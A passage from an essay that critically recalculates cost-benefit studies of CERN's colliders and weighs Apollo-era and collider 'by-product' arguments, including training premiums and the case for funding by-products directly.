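Some of the study's choices kept this figure low. It assumed that people without a higher education would pay nothing, which is surely too pessimistic, and students who would have paid more than €2 had no way to say so. But the study also raised the figure by adding up 30 yearly payments without discounting them, on the grounds that non-use value belongs to a single moment. Discounting the payments at the study's usual 3% would reduce the €3.2 billion to about €2.1 billion, and the expected gain from €2.9 billion to €1.8 billion.

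Students may also have overstated what they would pay, because nobody was going to collect the €2. A student might offer the same amount for a telescope, a coral reef and a cathedral when asked about each one separately, but object to paying for all three. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some students were thinking of future medical uses when they answered, although the question was supposed to measure the value of knowledge for its own sake.

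### The balance recalculated

Without non-use value, the LHC makes a small loss. This is the closest available test of the strong claim that by-products alone repay the cost, because non-use value is mostly the value of the science itself. The next table also halves the suppliers' profits, which amounts to using a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 3 and is within the range of the earlier surveys. The last row halves the value of GEANT4 as well.

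| Version | Benefits, billions of euros | Gain or loss, billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 16.4 | +2.9 |
| Suppliers' profits halved | 15.4 | +1.9 |
| No non-use value | 13.2 | −0.3 |
| Both changes | 12.2 | −1.3 |
| Both changes, GEANT4 halved | 10.8 | −2.7 |

If we accept the rest of the study, the LHC's by-products in this table come to 98% of its costs, which is more than a sceptic might expect. Given the uncertainty, that means it has close to an even chance of breaking even. But the result depends on the generous value for GEANT4, the assumption about scientists' salaries and, even more, the value for training, which is the largest benefit.

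So the LHC study does not establish the strong claim, but it gives good support to the moderate one, that by-products lower the net cost of research. Even in the last row, the by-products are worth €10.8 billion, which would leave a net cost of €2.7 billion for the science to justify.

### The high-luminosity upgrade

CERN has shut down the LHC for about four years to install an upgrade that will raise its luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it can produce in a given time, by a factor of five to seven. More collisions give physicists a better chance of seeing very rare events.

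At the invitation of CERN's planning group for a future collider, the Milan team also carried out a cost-benefit study of the LHC upgrade. *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022) compared upgrading the LHC and running it until 2038 with running the existing machine until about 2031 and then switching it off. CERN Courier put the difference in cost at about 2.9 billion Swiss francs. The study found that the extra benefits would be 1.8 times the extra costs, which implies extra benefits of about 5.2 billion francs and a net gain of about 2.3 billion.

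Training accounts for 40% of these benefits, suppliers' profits for 29%, non-use value for 11% and software for 8.5%. If we remove the non-use value and halve the suppliers' profits, as in the table for the LHC, the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.3. The upgrade's benefits therefore still exceed its costs under these assumptions, unlike those of the original collider. This makes sense because CERN already has the tunnel and most of the machine, so it pays less for each additional year of research and training.

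The study's best-known figure is a 94% chance of a gain, which Bastianin and colleagues calculated from 50,000 simulations of the whole LHC programme from 1993 to 2038. It is the chance that the programme, including the upgrade, will be worth more than it cost. Most people deciding about an upgrade would want to know the chance that the additional spending will pay off, but the simulations don't show this.

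CERN's *Predicting the economic impact of the High-Luminosity LHC*, published in September 2026, mixes up the two results. It explains that only the difference between the two futures is credited to the upgrade, but then gives the 94% as though it described this difference. It also says that the upgrade should return nearly twice its cost, which is a fair description of 1.8. An earlier CERN notice, *Society benefits from investing in particle physics*, described the 1.8 francs as a return "purely in financial terms", although the total includes non-use value and the benefits of museum visits, which nobody receives as money.

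The 94% also looks less secure because the simulations left out suppliers' losses. Suppliers' profit margins averaged 13% but varied so much that about one draw in ten would have been a loss. The researchers excluded these draws to avoid multiplying the losses by 3. That is understandable, but it removes some of the bad outcomes that a risk analysis is supposed to include, and it raises the average margin to about 15%. The multiplier still came from the surveys of the 1970s and 1980s.

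When the researchers assumed total costs 11% higher than expected, the chance of a gain fell to 80%. CERN had already spent much of the total, so an 11% rise would require a considerably larger percentage overrun on the remaining spending. However, the SSC's estimated cost roughly doubled in five years. An earlier summary of the same project, Bastianin (2021), in *Findings from the LHC/HL-LHC Programme*, gave a 13% chance of a loss and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.7. In the later study, the chance of a loss is about 6%, so modest revisions to the model roughly halved it.

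### The Future Circular Collider

CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new tunnel about 90 kilometres around. The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with positrons to produce large numbers of Higgs bosons for study. It would cost about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). That is roughly twelve years of the member states' current contributions to CERN.

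Economists have also studied the costs and benefits of the proposed Future Circular Collider. *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025) came out of a project that the European Union co-funded. Its authors work at CERN, the French research agency CNRS, the University of Milan and CSIL, a Milan consultancy that also worked on the studies of the LHC and its upgrade. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* says the collider has "a positive benefit-cost ratio" even under the strictest assumptions. Any project with some benefits has a positive ratio, so this presumably means a ratio above 1.

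The FCC accounts improve on the earlier ones by deducting environmental damage, which the LHC and upgrade studies treated as negligible. But they also use a lower discount rate, which a CERN presentation of the results gives as 2%, compared with 3% in the LHC study. The difference matters a great deal because people trained on the FCC would still be earning extra pay late in the century. A benefit of €1 billion in 50 years is worth €228 million today at 3% and €372 million at 2%, or 63% more. There are respectable arguments for either rate, but a fair comparison of the FCC's result with the LHC's requires adjusting for the difference.

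The upgrade's ratio of 1.8 is probably a poor guide to the FCC. The Milan team wrote in 2018 that future colliders should bring the same kinds of benefits on a larger scale. The costs would be larger too, and CERN would have to dig a new tunnel and fill it with new equipment. In that respect the FCC is more like the original LHC, which had a ratio of 1.2 even though it used an existing tunnel.

CERN's *Impact* (2026), a brochure for the public, also cites surveys of what people would pay for the FCC. It says they value the project at more than its annual cost to the member states, but gives neither amount. It adds that the project would generate 800,000 person-years of employment. Like NASA's activity totals, this figure doesn't show how many of those people would otherwise have been out of work. In *Building CERN's Future Circular Collider* (2023), an Austrian estimate of the project's effects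 on output and jobs, Streicher expects spending by around 300,000 tourists a year. CERN already receives 400,000 visitors a year, so some of those tourists might well come without a new collider.

As of late 2026, nobody has agreed to pay for the proposed collider. In May, Feresin (2026) reported in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the scientific case was settled but the funding was not. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, published in July, the physicist Florencia Canelli (2026) also considers the scientific case clear but construction "far from guaranteed". In October, WinFuture reported that CERN still faced difficult negotiations. CERN's council has given itself until 2028 to be ready to decide.

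### What a positive balance leaves open

Even if the estimated gain of €2.9 billion were accurate, it would show only that building the LHC was better than the average alternative use of the money, which the 3% discount rate represents. It would not show that the LHC was the best use, because a government with €13.5 billion to spend on research could have more projects that pass the same test than it can fund.

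A ratio of 1.2 is low compared with the several dollars per dollar that Jones and Summers estimated for research and development in general. Their method is very different, and it includes the practical uses of discoveries, which the LHC study leaves out. So the comparison doesn't prove that the LHC was a bad choice, but it does mean that CERN's supporters have to explain why a ratio slightly above 1 is enough to show it was a good one.

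Raising a euro in tax usually costs society more than a euro, because people respond by working or investing less. The LHC study leaves out this extra cost, following the European Commission's guidance for projects that several countries fund together. Including it would reduce the study's expected gain, which would disappear if each euro of public money cost society €1.21. Florio and colleagues believe the gain would survive the usual estimates of this cost, but that applies only to their published balance, not to the less favourable versions above.

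A more basic objection is that the method doesn't distinguish a good collider from a useless one. Suppose CERN could build either of two machines at the same price, with the same suppliers and the same number of students, but only one could discover anything. The benefits from training, software and suppliers' profits would be identical. Only the survey of non-use value might differ, and only if the public knew which machine could make discoveries. Bastianin says that the results do not depend on a facility's scientific usefulness and cannot be used to rank facilities by their potential for discovery.

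Other researchers doubt that anyone should attempt such a calculation. Florio and colleagues quote a 2007 review by Martin and Tang, which concluded that nobody could say how the total benefits of basic research compare with public investment in it. The OECD chose a qualitative approach for its 2014 study of CERN, partly because it expected criticism of any numbers. These doubts seem too pessimistic, because the Milan team published its assumptions. Anyone who thinks the estimate of suppliers' profits is too high can halve it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a list of success stories.

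The results would be easier to trust if more of the work came from people without ties to CERN. CERN invited the upgrade study, its staff helped write the FCC report, and CSIL worked on the 2026 assessment of CERN's benefits as well as the earlier studies. These ties don't show that anyone distorted a figure, but the studies contain dozens of judgement calls, such as what GEANT4 is worth and whether to discount a student's €2. A team with no connection to CERN might have made quite a few of them differently.

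## Trained scientists and engineers as a by-product

Training is the largest single benefit in the cost-benefit studies of the LHC and its upgrade. It is also the by-product CERN can most safely promise, because a large experiment can't run without students. In June 2026 CERN said that "People are central to CERN's contribution to society" and reported that 95% of 982 former members who answered a survey thought the laboratory had helped their careers. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) also calls future colliders "a human capital formation project". Human capital means the skills people acquire, which economists usually value by the extra pay those skills bring.

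CERN trains people, but it is much harder to tell whether they end up more productive than they would have been after training elsewhere.

### Who passes through CERN and where they go

At the end of 2025, 3,677 doctoral students were working on experiments at CERN, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Two-thirds of them worked on ATLAS and CMS, the two largest LHC experiments. Most doctoral students belong to universities elsewhere and spend only part of their time in Geneva. CERN's own doctoral programme had 258 students, and another 1,235 people held its fellowships and graduate posts.

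In *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures*, Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues (2025) analysed the careers of 196 former CERN researchers aged 40 or under. Half worked in industry and finance, 41% in universities and research, and 9% in public administration and non-profit organisations. Most of the engineers had gone into industry, while the physicists were split almost evenly between industry and research.

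An earlier survey, described in CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019), looked separately at people who had left particle physics. Of these, 63% worked in the private sector, often in information technology or finance, and 70% thought CERN had helped them find a job outside the field. Only 20–30% of the people contacted replied, so the article warns that the respondents don't represent everyone who has worked at CERN.

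The same survey found that 70% of those who left did so mainly because the route to a permanent post was long and uncertain. This suggests that industry gets many of its CERN-trained staff because particle physics trains more people than it can employ. That may be good for industry, but most of these people had not planned to leave.

### How the studies value the training

Florio and colleagues estimated that about 19,400 students and 17,400 postdoctoral researchers would train on the LHC between 1993 and 2025. They asked 384 current and former trainees how much the experience would add to their pay. The average answer from those who already had jobs was 9.3%. The economists then added about 2.5 percentage points, because some trainees had moved from research into better-paid work, and applied the total of 11.8% to typical American salaries over a 40-year career.

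For a constant salary, the calculation comes down to one formula:

value = salary × premium × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Here r is the discount rate and n is the number of years the premium lasts. For someone who would earn €60,000 a year without CERN, a premium of 11.8% adds €7,080 a year, or €283,000 over 40 years. Discounting at 3% reduces this to about €164,000. Multiplying by 36,800 trainees gives €6.0 billion, close to the study's €5.5 billion. The study instead used salaries that rise with experience and allowed for the different dates at which people trained.

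The result depends heavily on the size of the premium and how long it lasts. This table shows the value for the same person under different assumptions.

| Premium | Lasting 40 years | Lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | €164,000 | €60,000 |
| 7% | €97,000 | €36,000 |
| 2% | €28,000 | €10,000 |

A 7% premium for ten years is worth less than a quarter as much as an 11.8% premium for forty years. Scaling down the LHC's training benefit in the same way would leave about €1.2 billion and turn the study's overall gain into a loss.

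### Where the premium comes from

The 9.3% is based on trainees' opinions. The survey asked them how much higher they expected their salary to be than "that earned by somebody else", and offered ranges from 0% to more than 30%. As Delugas and colleagues point out, a student had to predict their own career, predict the careers of people who had not gone to CERN, and work out the difference. Former students had seen the job market, but they still had to guess what they would have earned if they had not gone to CERN.

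*A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?* (2016) used 318 of these responses and reported a premium of 5–12%. Delugas and colleagues argue that these percentages show how much more likely people with an average stay at CERN were to report a salary in one of the higher bands than in the lowest, not how much more they earned.

*The Value of Human Capital Formation at CERN* tried to confirm the trainees' answers by surveying the leaders of their research teams. In one such survey, 322 leaders gave their opinion of a premium of 4–12%. About 54% called it reasonable, 31% had expected more and 2% less. But the question supplied the range, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. Team leaders also have an interest in believing they train people well.

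Delugas and colleagues improved on this by collecting actual salaries from people who had left CERN. They used a regression to relate pay to length of stay, controlling for education, work experience, country and type of job. They concluded that an average stay of 3.4 years raises pay by 7%, with a range of 2–10%. The 7% is worth about €5,400 a year on the average salary in their sample.

This is the best of the estimates, but everyone in the sample had been to CERN, so the regression can only compare longer stays with shorter ones. Its published coefficients imply that people who stayed for five years earn roughly 20% more than people who stayed for one. That is hard to reconcile with a premium of only 7% for an entire average stay, and it suggests that people who stay longer tend to have other advantages. For example, CERN may be more likely to keep its most able people.

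Delugas and colleagues also argue that CERN makes people more productive and doesn't just impress employers. The difference matters a great deal for public funding, because society is no richer if having CERN on a CV only decides which of two equally able engineers gets a job. Comparing self-employed people, who have no employer to impress, could help test this, but the sample included only three. Trainees who stayed longer reported learning more skills. However, those who reported more technical skills did not earn more once the regression controlled for length of stay, so the evidence that skills explain the premium is weak.

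### The missing comparison group

People who get into CERN would probably have done well anyway, so a fair test of CERN's training would compare them with equally able and ambitious people who trained elsewhere. These could be doctoral students from the same university departments who worked on other experiments. Applicants who narrowly missed a CERN fellowship might be a better comparison group, since they should be very similar to those who narrowly won one.

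None of these salary studies has such a control group. Florio and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have used one, but that most LHC trainees had started too recently. That was a reasonable excuse in 2016 but no longer is. Delugas and colleagues concede that they could not estimate a "true" premium without a control group, and suggest looking for one at the trainees' home institutions.

A simple wage comparison can be very misleading if it doesn't account for ability. Delugas and colleagues cite research on ordinary workplace training in Norway that found a wage gain of only about 1% after allowing for who received the training. A Dutch study found no significant gain. CERN's training is much longer than a company course, so its effect could well be larger.

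Other funders have made some kind of comparison. The European Union pays for doctoral training through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks, and a study found that their graduates were three times more likely than other researchers to get jobs outside universities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New study confirms strong added value of MSCA Doctoral Networks* (2026). The networks choose their students too, so selection may explain some of that difference.

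### A premium until retirement

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* estimates the training benefit of CERN's proposed next collider at 20.7 billion Swiss francs, or 5.0 billion after discounting. It assumes that people trained on the project will earn 2–10% more until retirement than they otherwise would.

That assumption fits badly with research by Delugas and colleagues, funded by a study project for the same collider. When they repeated their analysis on former CERN researchers over 40, they found no statistically significant effect of time at CERN on pay. The group had only 111 people and the estimate was imprecise, so the premium may persist after 40. But they took the result as support for the view that training matters most early in a career. If so, the collider's accounts should not credit CERN with extra pay for people in their fifties.

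The feasibility report also states that a survey "involving approximately 2600 individuals" supports its range. This appears to be the survey that Delugas and colleagues used. If so, 2,600 is the number of people who received the questionnaire, of whom 710 answered and 196 were suitable for the analysis.

### Doctorates in the Apollo years

Supporters of space exploration make a similar claim about Apollo. American universities awarded about 10,000 doctorates in 1960 and nearly 30,000 in 1970, and people sometimes attribute this rise to the Moon programme.

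In 1962 NASA started the Sustaining University Program, which gave universities money for buildings, research and doctoral students. It supported roughly 5,000 students before NASA wound it down around the end of the decade. That would be about 5% of the 100,000 or so doctorates in science and engineering that American universities awarded during the 1960s. Some of these students would have found another grant, so the share who trained because of the program is smaller.

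NASA's contracts may have done more than its grants to attract people to engineering, because they created well-paid jobs. But the rise in science and engineering doctorates had other causes. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and three years before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, Congress passed a law to fund graduate study. Universities were also expanding, and for much of the 1960s graduate students could postpone military service. Doctorates in the humanities more than doubled as well, which Apollo is unlikely to explain.

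### Children who watched the Moon landings

Many scientists say Apollo is the reason they became scientists. In 2009 the journal *Nature* polled about 800 researchers who had published in it, and around half said the Moon landings had inspired them. Their accounts should be taken seriously, but they don't show how many scientists there would have been without Apollo. A child who loved rockets in 1969 might have loved computers or dinosaurs instead and still become a scientist. The poll also left out people who were just as excited by the landings but didn't become scientists.

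If Apollo had a very large effect on how many children became scientists, it should show up in the number of doctorates earned later. A ten-year-old who watched the first landing would typically have finished a doctorate in the second half of the 1980s. Americans earned fewer doctorates in science and engineering in the mid-1980s than in the early 1970s, although the later generation was larger. Apollo may still have had an effect, because jobs for scientists had become scarcer and the fall might have been worse without it. Apollo may also have inspired people who became engineers or teachers without taking a doctorate.

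The National Research Council's 2014 report on human spaceflight accepted that space missions inspire students, but noted that becoming a scientist takes much more than inspiration. It also noted that the influence of astronauts is difficult to separate from that of robotic missions.

### Engineers taken from other work

Some critics thought Apollo was taking talent that other fields needed. Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, told a Senate committee in 1963 that the space programme was drawing able people away from almost every other area of science and might delay progress against cancer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a similar case the next year in his book *The Moon-Doggle*. NASA's defenders replied that the programme employed only a small percentage of the country's scientists and engineers.

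That reply is weaker than it looks, because a small share of all engineers could still be a large share of the best ones in electronics or guidance. Training an engineer takes years, so in the short run NASA could get more engineers only by hiring people who would otherwise have done other work.

Later evidence supports part of the critics' argument. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Some of the money therefore went to higher salaries instead of more research, and private firms had to pay those salaries too. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. Kantor and Whalley found a low fiscal multiplier for NASA's contracts, which is also what we would expect if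 the contracts displaced other work.

NASA had to pay its engineers roughly what other employers would have paid, so its budget already includes much of what the economy gave up. Subtracting all of the displaced work from Apollo's benefits would therefore count much of it twice. But the budget doesn't include the spillovers from the work the engineers would have done elsewhere. If an engineer would have invented a better machine tool, for example, other firms would have benefited by copying it, and the engineer's salary doesn't include that benefit.

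The same reasoning applies to skills, because engineers learn on any demanding job. Suppose that eight years on Apollo made an engineer 5% more productive in later work. If eight years of designing airliners would have added 4%, Apollo's net contribution was only one percentage point. If the airliners would have added 6%, Apollo left the engineer less productive than the airliner work would have. Nobody has measured these two figures for Apollo's staff, so the net gain could be large, small or negative.

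### After the Super Collider

The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 offers a rough test of how well physicists' skills transfer, because many people suddenly had to find other work. In *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, published four months later, Hsu described what had happened to physicists at Harvard and nearby universities. Most of the Harvard professors could go back to other projects. Some hoped to join the LHC, while Anthony Mann of Tufts University, who had been working full-time on the Super Collider, planned to turn to neutrinos and other subjects that didn't require an accelerator. Two Harvard engineers lost their jobs.

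Many new physics PhDs were going to Wall Street, and Mann thought that "the training carries over amazingly readily". This is only one physicist's impression, but it agrees with later surveys of people who left CERN for finance and software. Banks presumably hired them for their mathematics, programming and practice at extracting weak signals from large amounts of data.

However, these PhDs are poor evidence for building colliders. Hsu reports that most graduate students had not worked on the Super Collider, because it was so far from completion. They had learnt their skills on smaller or existing experiments, or in theoretical work, and those skills transferred even though Congress never paid to finish the machine. Students could probably have learnt much the same skills in astronomy or climate science.

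Trainees' later pay may also be a poor guide to their value to society. A physicist who writes medical software is probably worth at least her salary to other people, whereas one who helps a bank trade slightly faster than its rivals may earn more, but much of the bank's profit comes from those rivals. The collider studies treat extra pay in either job as equally beneficial to society, and the LHC study raised its salary premium because some trainees had left research for better-paid work in sectors including finance.

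## Whether by-products should be funded directly instead

A government that wants trained physicists, better wire or medical scanners can pay for training, wire or scanners. This is the indirect-route objection: anyone who wants the by-products should pay for them directly. As an argument it runs:

1. Supporters want the project for the sake of its by-products.
2. The same money, spent directly on things of that kind, would produce more of them.
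3. A government should not pay the same price for less.
4. So the by-products are no reason to choose the project over direct spending.

Even if this conclusion is right, the project may still be worthwhile, because people may want the Moon landing or the discovery for its own sake.

Etzioni made this argument against Apollo in *The Moon-Doggle* and again in *The Apollo Project Question No One Dares Ask*, published in The National Interest in 2019 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first landing. He accepts that Apollo had useful side effects, but writes that burning fifty billion dollars would also give some heat and light, and that missions on Earth would have side effects too.

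Carl Sagan is a more surprising critic, because he spent much of his life promoting space exploration. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, mocked the offer of an $80 billion Moon programme with "a free stickless frying pan" thrown in. He was just as dismissive of the Reagan-era plan for X-ray lasers powered by hydrogen bombs, whose promoters had promised better laser surgery. (Sagan himself wrongly credited the space programme with Tang.)

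In Scientific American's *The World Doesn’t Need a New Gigantic Particle Collider*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder applies the objection to CERN's proposed collider. She grants that large projects help education and infrastructure but says this is "not specific to particle colliders". If those benefits are the aim, she would rather fund research that society needs, such as an international centre for climate prediction, at about $1 billion over ten years, or a centre for modelling epidemics. Comparing the collider with these centres is more useful than comparing it with a frying pan, because either centre would have by-products too.

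The second premise needs the most support. It is almost certainly true of any single named product, but much harder to establish for everything a project might produce. The National Research Council's 2014 report contains findings that support each side. The council thought the countable benefits of human spaceflight were unlikely ever to repay the cost. But it also held that nobody can reliably compare the returns on spaceflight with those on other government research, which is the comparison the second premise makes.

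### A worked comparison

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and yields by-products worth $4 billion that would not have existed without it. If the same $10 billion spent directly on useful research would yield results worth $12 billion, the mission itself must be worth more than $8 billion for the project to be the better use of the money.

If the alternative is to spend nothing, the mission and its by-products must together be worth at least $10 billion, so the mission itself must be worth at least $6 billion. If the alternative is the direct programme, the total must be at least $12 billion, so the mission itself must be worth at least $8 billion. The table shows three possible values.

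| Value of the mission itself | Value with by-products | Gain or loss from the project | Gain from direct research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $9 billion | −$1 billion | +$2 billion |
| $7 billion | $11 billion | +$1 billion | +$2 billion |
| $9 billion | $13 billion | +$3 billion | +$2 billion |

By-products lower the bar by $4 billion in both comparisons, but they don't clear it.

Sagan called spinoff justifications an admission that a programme "can't stand on its own two feet". That is true of the mission in the last row, which costs $10 billion and is worth $9 billion without its by-products. But with them it is a better choice than funding the research directly, so Sagan goes too far, and the mission's supporters would be right to mention its by-products.

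Whether direct funding is better depends on what the direct research would yield. In the Milan team's study, the Large Hadron Collider's by-products were worth €0.3 billion less than its €13.5 billion cost, so the science had to be worth only €0.3 billion for the collider to match spending nothing. To match direct research that returns €1.20 per euro, the science would have to be worth €3.0 billion, slightly less than the study's estimate of €3.2 billion. To match direct research that returns €3 per euro, it would have to be worth €27.3 billion. Some economists do put the return on research in general that high, though they count the practical uses of discoveries.

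### Stuhlinger's letter to a nun

In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, asked the NASA scientist Ernst Stuhlinger how he could suggest spending billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. His reply of 6 May, which NASA later published, is probably the fullest popular defence of spending on space. Som (2008) told an astronautical congress that he knew of no more complete answer.

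In *Why Explore Space?*, Stuhlinger (1970) answered Sister Mary Jucunda partly with by-products, so the indirect-route objection applies to his answer. She did not raise that objection herself, because she wanted food for children, not better technology. Stuhlinger made the strong claim, predicting that the spinoffs from a Mars project alone would be "worth many times the cost", but he offered no calculation.

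The letter is best known for a story that Stuhlinger calls "supposedly true". About 400 years ago, a German count took a lens grinder into his household and paid him to improve his lenses. The townspeople, who were suffering from plague, thought this was a waste of money. But the work, along with similar work elsewhere, led to the microscope. Stuhlinger concludes that the count did more to relieve suffering than he would have done by giving everything to the poor.

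The story is an example of direct funding. The count paid for better lenses and got them, though he didn't know what people would one day do with them. For the story to support the spinoff argument, he would have had to pay for something else, such as a sea voyage, and get the microscope as a by-product. The townspeople's objection also had some merit, because plague had largely disappeared from western Europe by the 1720s, and nobody identified the bacterium that causes it until 1894.

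Stuhlinger's best practical example has the same problem. He expected satellites that survey crops, soil and water to raise harvests by many billions of dollars a year, but a government can launch them without sending anyone to Mars. In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) recalls arguing in 1964 that near space would bring many more benefits than deep space, and Stuhlinger's satellites are good evidence for that view.

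Elsewhere in the letter, Stuhlinger states or implies all the main replies to the objection that by-products should be funded directly: nobody can name the best by-products in advance, a very hard goal forces advances that a direct approach would miss, spaceflight draws young people into science, and if NASA didn't get the money, hungry children wouldn't get it either.

### Surprises and hard problems

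The Web was a very valuable by-product that no government would have thought to order, so a government would be unwise to spend its whole research budget on products it can already describe. But surprises also come from small laboratories. Hossenfelder makes a similar point in *Motte and Bailey, Particle Physics Style* (2019) about physicists who want a larger collider so that they can "just look" for something new. Any new experiment would let them do that, so it is no reason to choose the most expensive one.

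Two Big Think articles draw opposite lessons from the history of quantum physics. *Expecting the unexpected* replies to Hossenfelder that much of the theory came from laboratory results nobody had predicted. The other article, which opposes the collider, says physicists developed the theory by working on mysteries they already knew about, such as the radiation from hot objects. Both accounts are partly right, but the experiments involved were small and cheap compared with a modern collider.

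The physicist William Happer, who ran the Department of Energy's research office until 1993, regretted the end of the Superconducting Super Collider. In *Diversity Needed in Federal Support of Basic Science*, Happer (1994) compared basic research to start-up companies. Most fail and a few pay off enormously, so a sensible investor backs many. That is good advice, but it counts against putting $10 billion into one machine when the same sum would pay for a thousand projects of $10 million each.

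Supporters who make this reply need evidence that giant projects yield more valuable surprises per dollar than a broad mix of smaller ones. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who supports building the next collider, concedes in *Sabineblogging* that a thousand $20-million projects might plausibly teach us more about reality than the collider would.

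There is better evidence for the argument that hard goals produce new technology. Stuhlinger wrote that technical progress often comes from setting "a goal of high challenge" rather than from a direct approach. The Tevatron is a fair example, because it needed tons of superconducting wire and no hospital would have ordered that much. Michael Griffin, then the head of NASA, made a much broader claim in his 2007 speech *Space Exploration*. He argued that space contractors have to work with unusual precision and that this raises standards throughout industry. He said of the value of this effect, "I can't calculate it, but I know it's there."

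Kantor and Whalley have since looked for something close to it, and found no detectable productivity gain among Apollo's contractors or their neighbours. Hard goals also don't have to be in space. Wartime radar and nuclear missiles forced manufacturers to make things they had never made before. A government could choose a hard goal that is useful in itself, such as an artificial kidney, and get the kidney as well as the by-products. Supporters of space missions and colliders would have to show that their projects stimulate more invention than goals like this. There are good examples of each kind, but no systematic comparison of the two.

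### Would the people and the money go elsewhere?

Stuhlinger wanted more young people to choose science and thought spaceflight would attract them. Sadeh writes that Apollo created an "imagination capital" that others used to interest students in science and engineering. But nobody has a good estimate of how many people became scientists because of Apollo, and later doctorate numbers show no obvious sign of a large effect. Sagan argued that if the aim is better science education, the money should be spent on teachers, school laboratories and scholarships.

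Critics of Apollo worried that it took talent from other fields, and Cranberg made the same argument against the Superconducting Super Collider in *What Cost the Supercollider*. A reader commenting on Aaronson's post adds that a very large grant gives a field prestige as well as money, so it can distort science even if the money would never have gone to anyone else.

The evidence that missions attract extra money is firmer. Texas sold a billion dollars in bonds to help build the SSC, and it is very unlikely that it would have done so for small physics laboratories in other states. But Texans still had to pay for it, so the extra money helps physicists more than it helps the country.

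The most realistic of the four replies is that cancelling a project would not free its money for other uses. Stuhlinger explained that Congress approves spending line by line, and that if it rejected NASA's request the funds "would simply not be levied from the taxpayer". Aaronson notes that cancelling the SSC brought other fields no extra money, and concludes that people should ask whether a collider is worth its price, not whether it is the best use of $20 billion for science.

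This reply can be put into the worked example. Let p be the chance that the money would go to the direct research, and assume that taxpayers otherwise keep it. In billions of dollars, the mission must then be worth at least:

6 + 2p

If p, the chance that the money would otherwise fund better research, is 10%, the mission must be worth $6.2 billion instead of $8 billion. Even if p is zero and the comparison with better research no longer applies, the mission must still be worth $6 billion, because taxpayers have their own uses for the money.

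The SSC is only one case, and p may be higher when a project begins than when it ends. Mervis reports in *More for SSC* that many analysts did not believe administration officials' promise that the SSC would not drain money from other research. According to Physics World, the machine's growing price inevitably reduced funding for other sciences. Money may therefore move from small projects to a large one and never move back. For CERN, p could be higher still. A British commenter on Hossenfelder's blog says that member states pay their contributions out of their general science budgets.

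A physicist who says that the money would not go to cancer research is probably right about what Congress would do. When members of Congress make the same claim, though, they are describing a choice that Congress could make differently.

### Wilson's answer to Senator Pastore

An advocate who doesn't rely on by-products avoids the objection that they should be funded directly. Robert Wilson did this in April 1969, when he asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to fund the accelerator that became Fermilab. Senator John Pastore asked whether the machine had anything to do with the country's security. Wilson said it had nothing to do with the military, and when Pastore pressed him he replied, "I cannot in honesty say it has any such application." Perricone reproduces the exchange in *Some Words of Wilson*.

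Pastore then asked whether the accelerator would help the United States compete with the Russians. Wilson answered that it would do so only in the long run, through "a developing technology". Otherwise, he said, it belonged with good painting, sculpture and poetry, the things Americans honour in their country. It would do nothing directly to defend the country "except to make it worth defending".

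Wilson could have cited a good by-product, proton therapy, which had been his own idea. He didn't mention it in this exchange, though Pastore had asked only about security and the Russians.

The exchange is weak evidence that candour works, though people often quote it as proof. According to WIST, a collection of quotations, Pastore already supported the accelerator, so Wilson didn't have to win him over. Steven Weinberg had less luck with a similar argument for the SSC. In a passage quoted by Jacobs (2012), he recalls a radio debate with a congressman who said he favoured science but had to set priorities. The congressman answered only "No" when Weinberg asked whether learning the laws of nature deserved a high priority.

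Leaving out by-products also understates the case for a project when the by-products are real. In the worked example, the mission must then be worth $10 billion instead of $6 billion, so a worthwhile project could be rejected. Leaving them out also doesn't answer Philip Anderson's argument that other fields of physics offer fundamental knowledge for less money.

### Reasons people have and reasons they give

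In his speech, Griffin was unusually frank about why people in his position talk about by-products. He distinguished the "Real Reasons" for exploring space, which he listed as competitiveness, curiosity and the wish to build monuments, from "Acceptable Reasons" such as economic benefit, scientific discovery and national security. Officials can debate the acceptable reasons in a policy meeting, but those reasons don't make anyone want to go to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *Real and Acceptable Reasons for Space Exploration* (2024), an interview in which Griffin returned to the subject, puts technology spinoffs among the acceptable reasons.

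Persuading the public with reasons that are not one's own is not necessarily dishonest, because those reasons can still be true. Taxpayers can benefit from a better scanner without sharing a physicist's curiosity. Griffin believes that the acceptable reasons are true as well, and in the same speech he told his audience that Teflon, Tang and Velcro did not come from the space programme.

Citing by-products is a problem when the claim is false or when the speaker hides how little it supports. Hossenfelder wrote in 2018 that she would like to see a larger collider, "but not if it takes lies to trick taxpayers", a remark she repeats in *Does the world need a larger particle collider?* (2019). She was referring to predictions of new particles, but the same standard should apply to claims about by-products. The official who credited MRI to the SSC's own magnets did not meet that standard, whether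 he was lying or just badly briefed.

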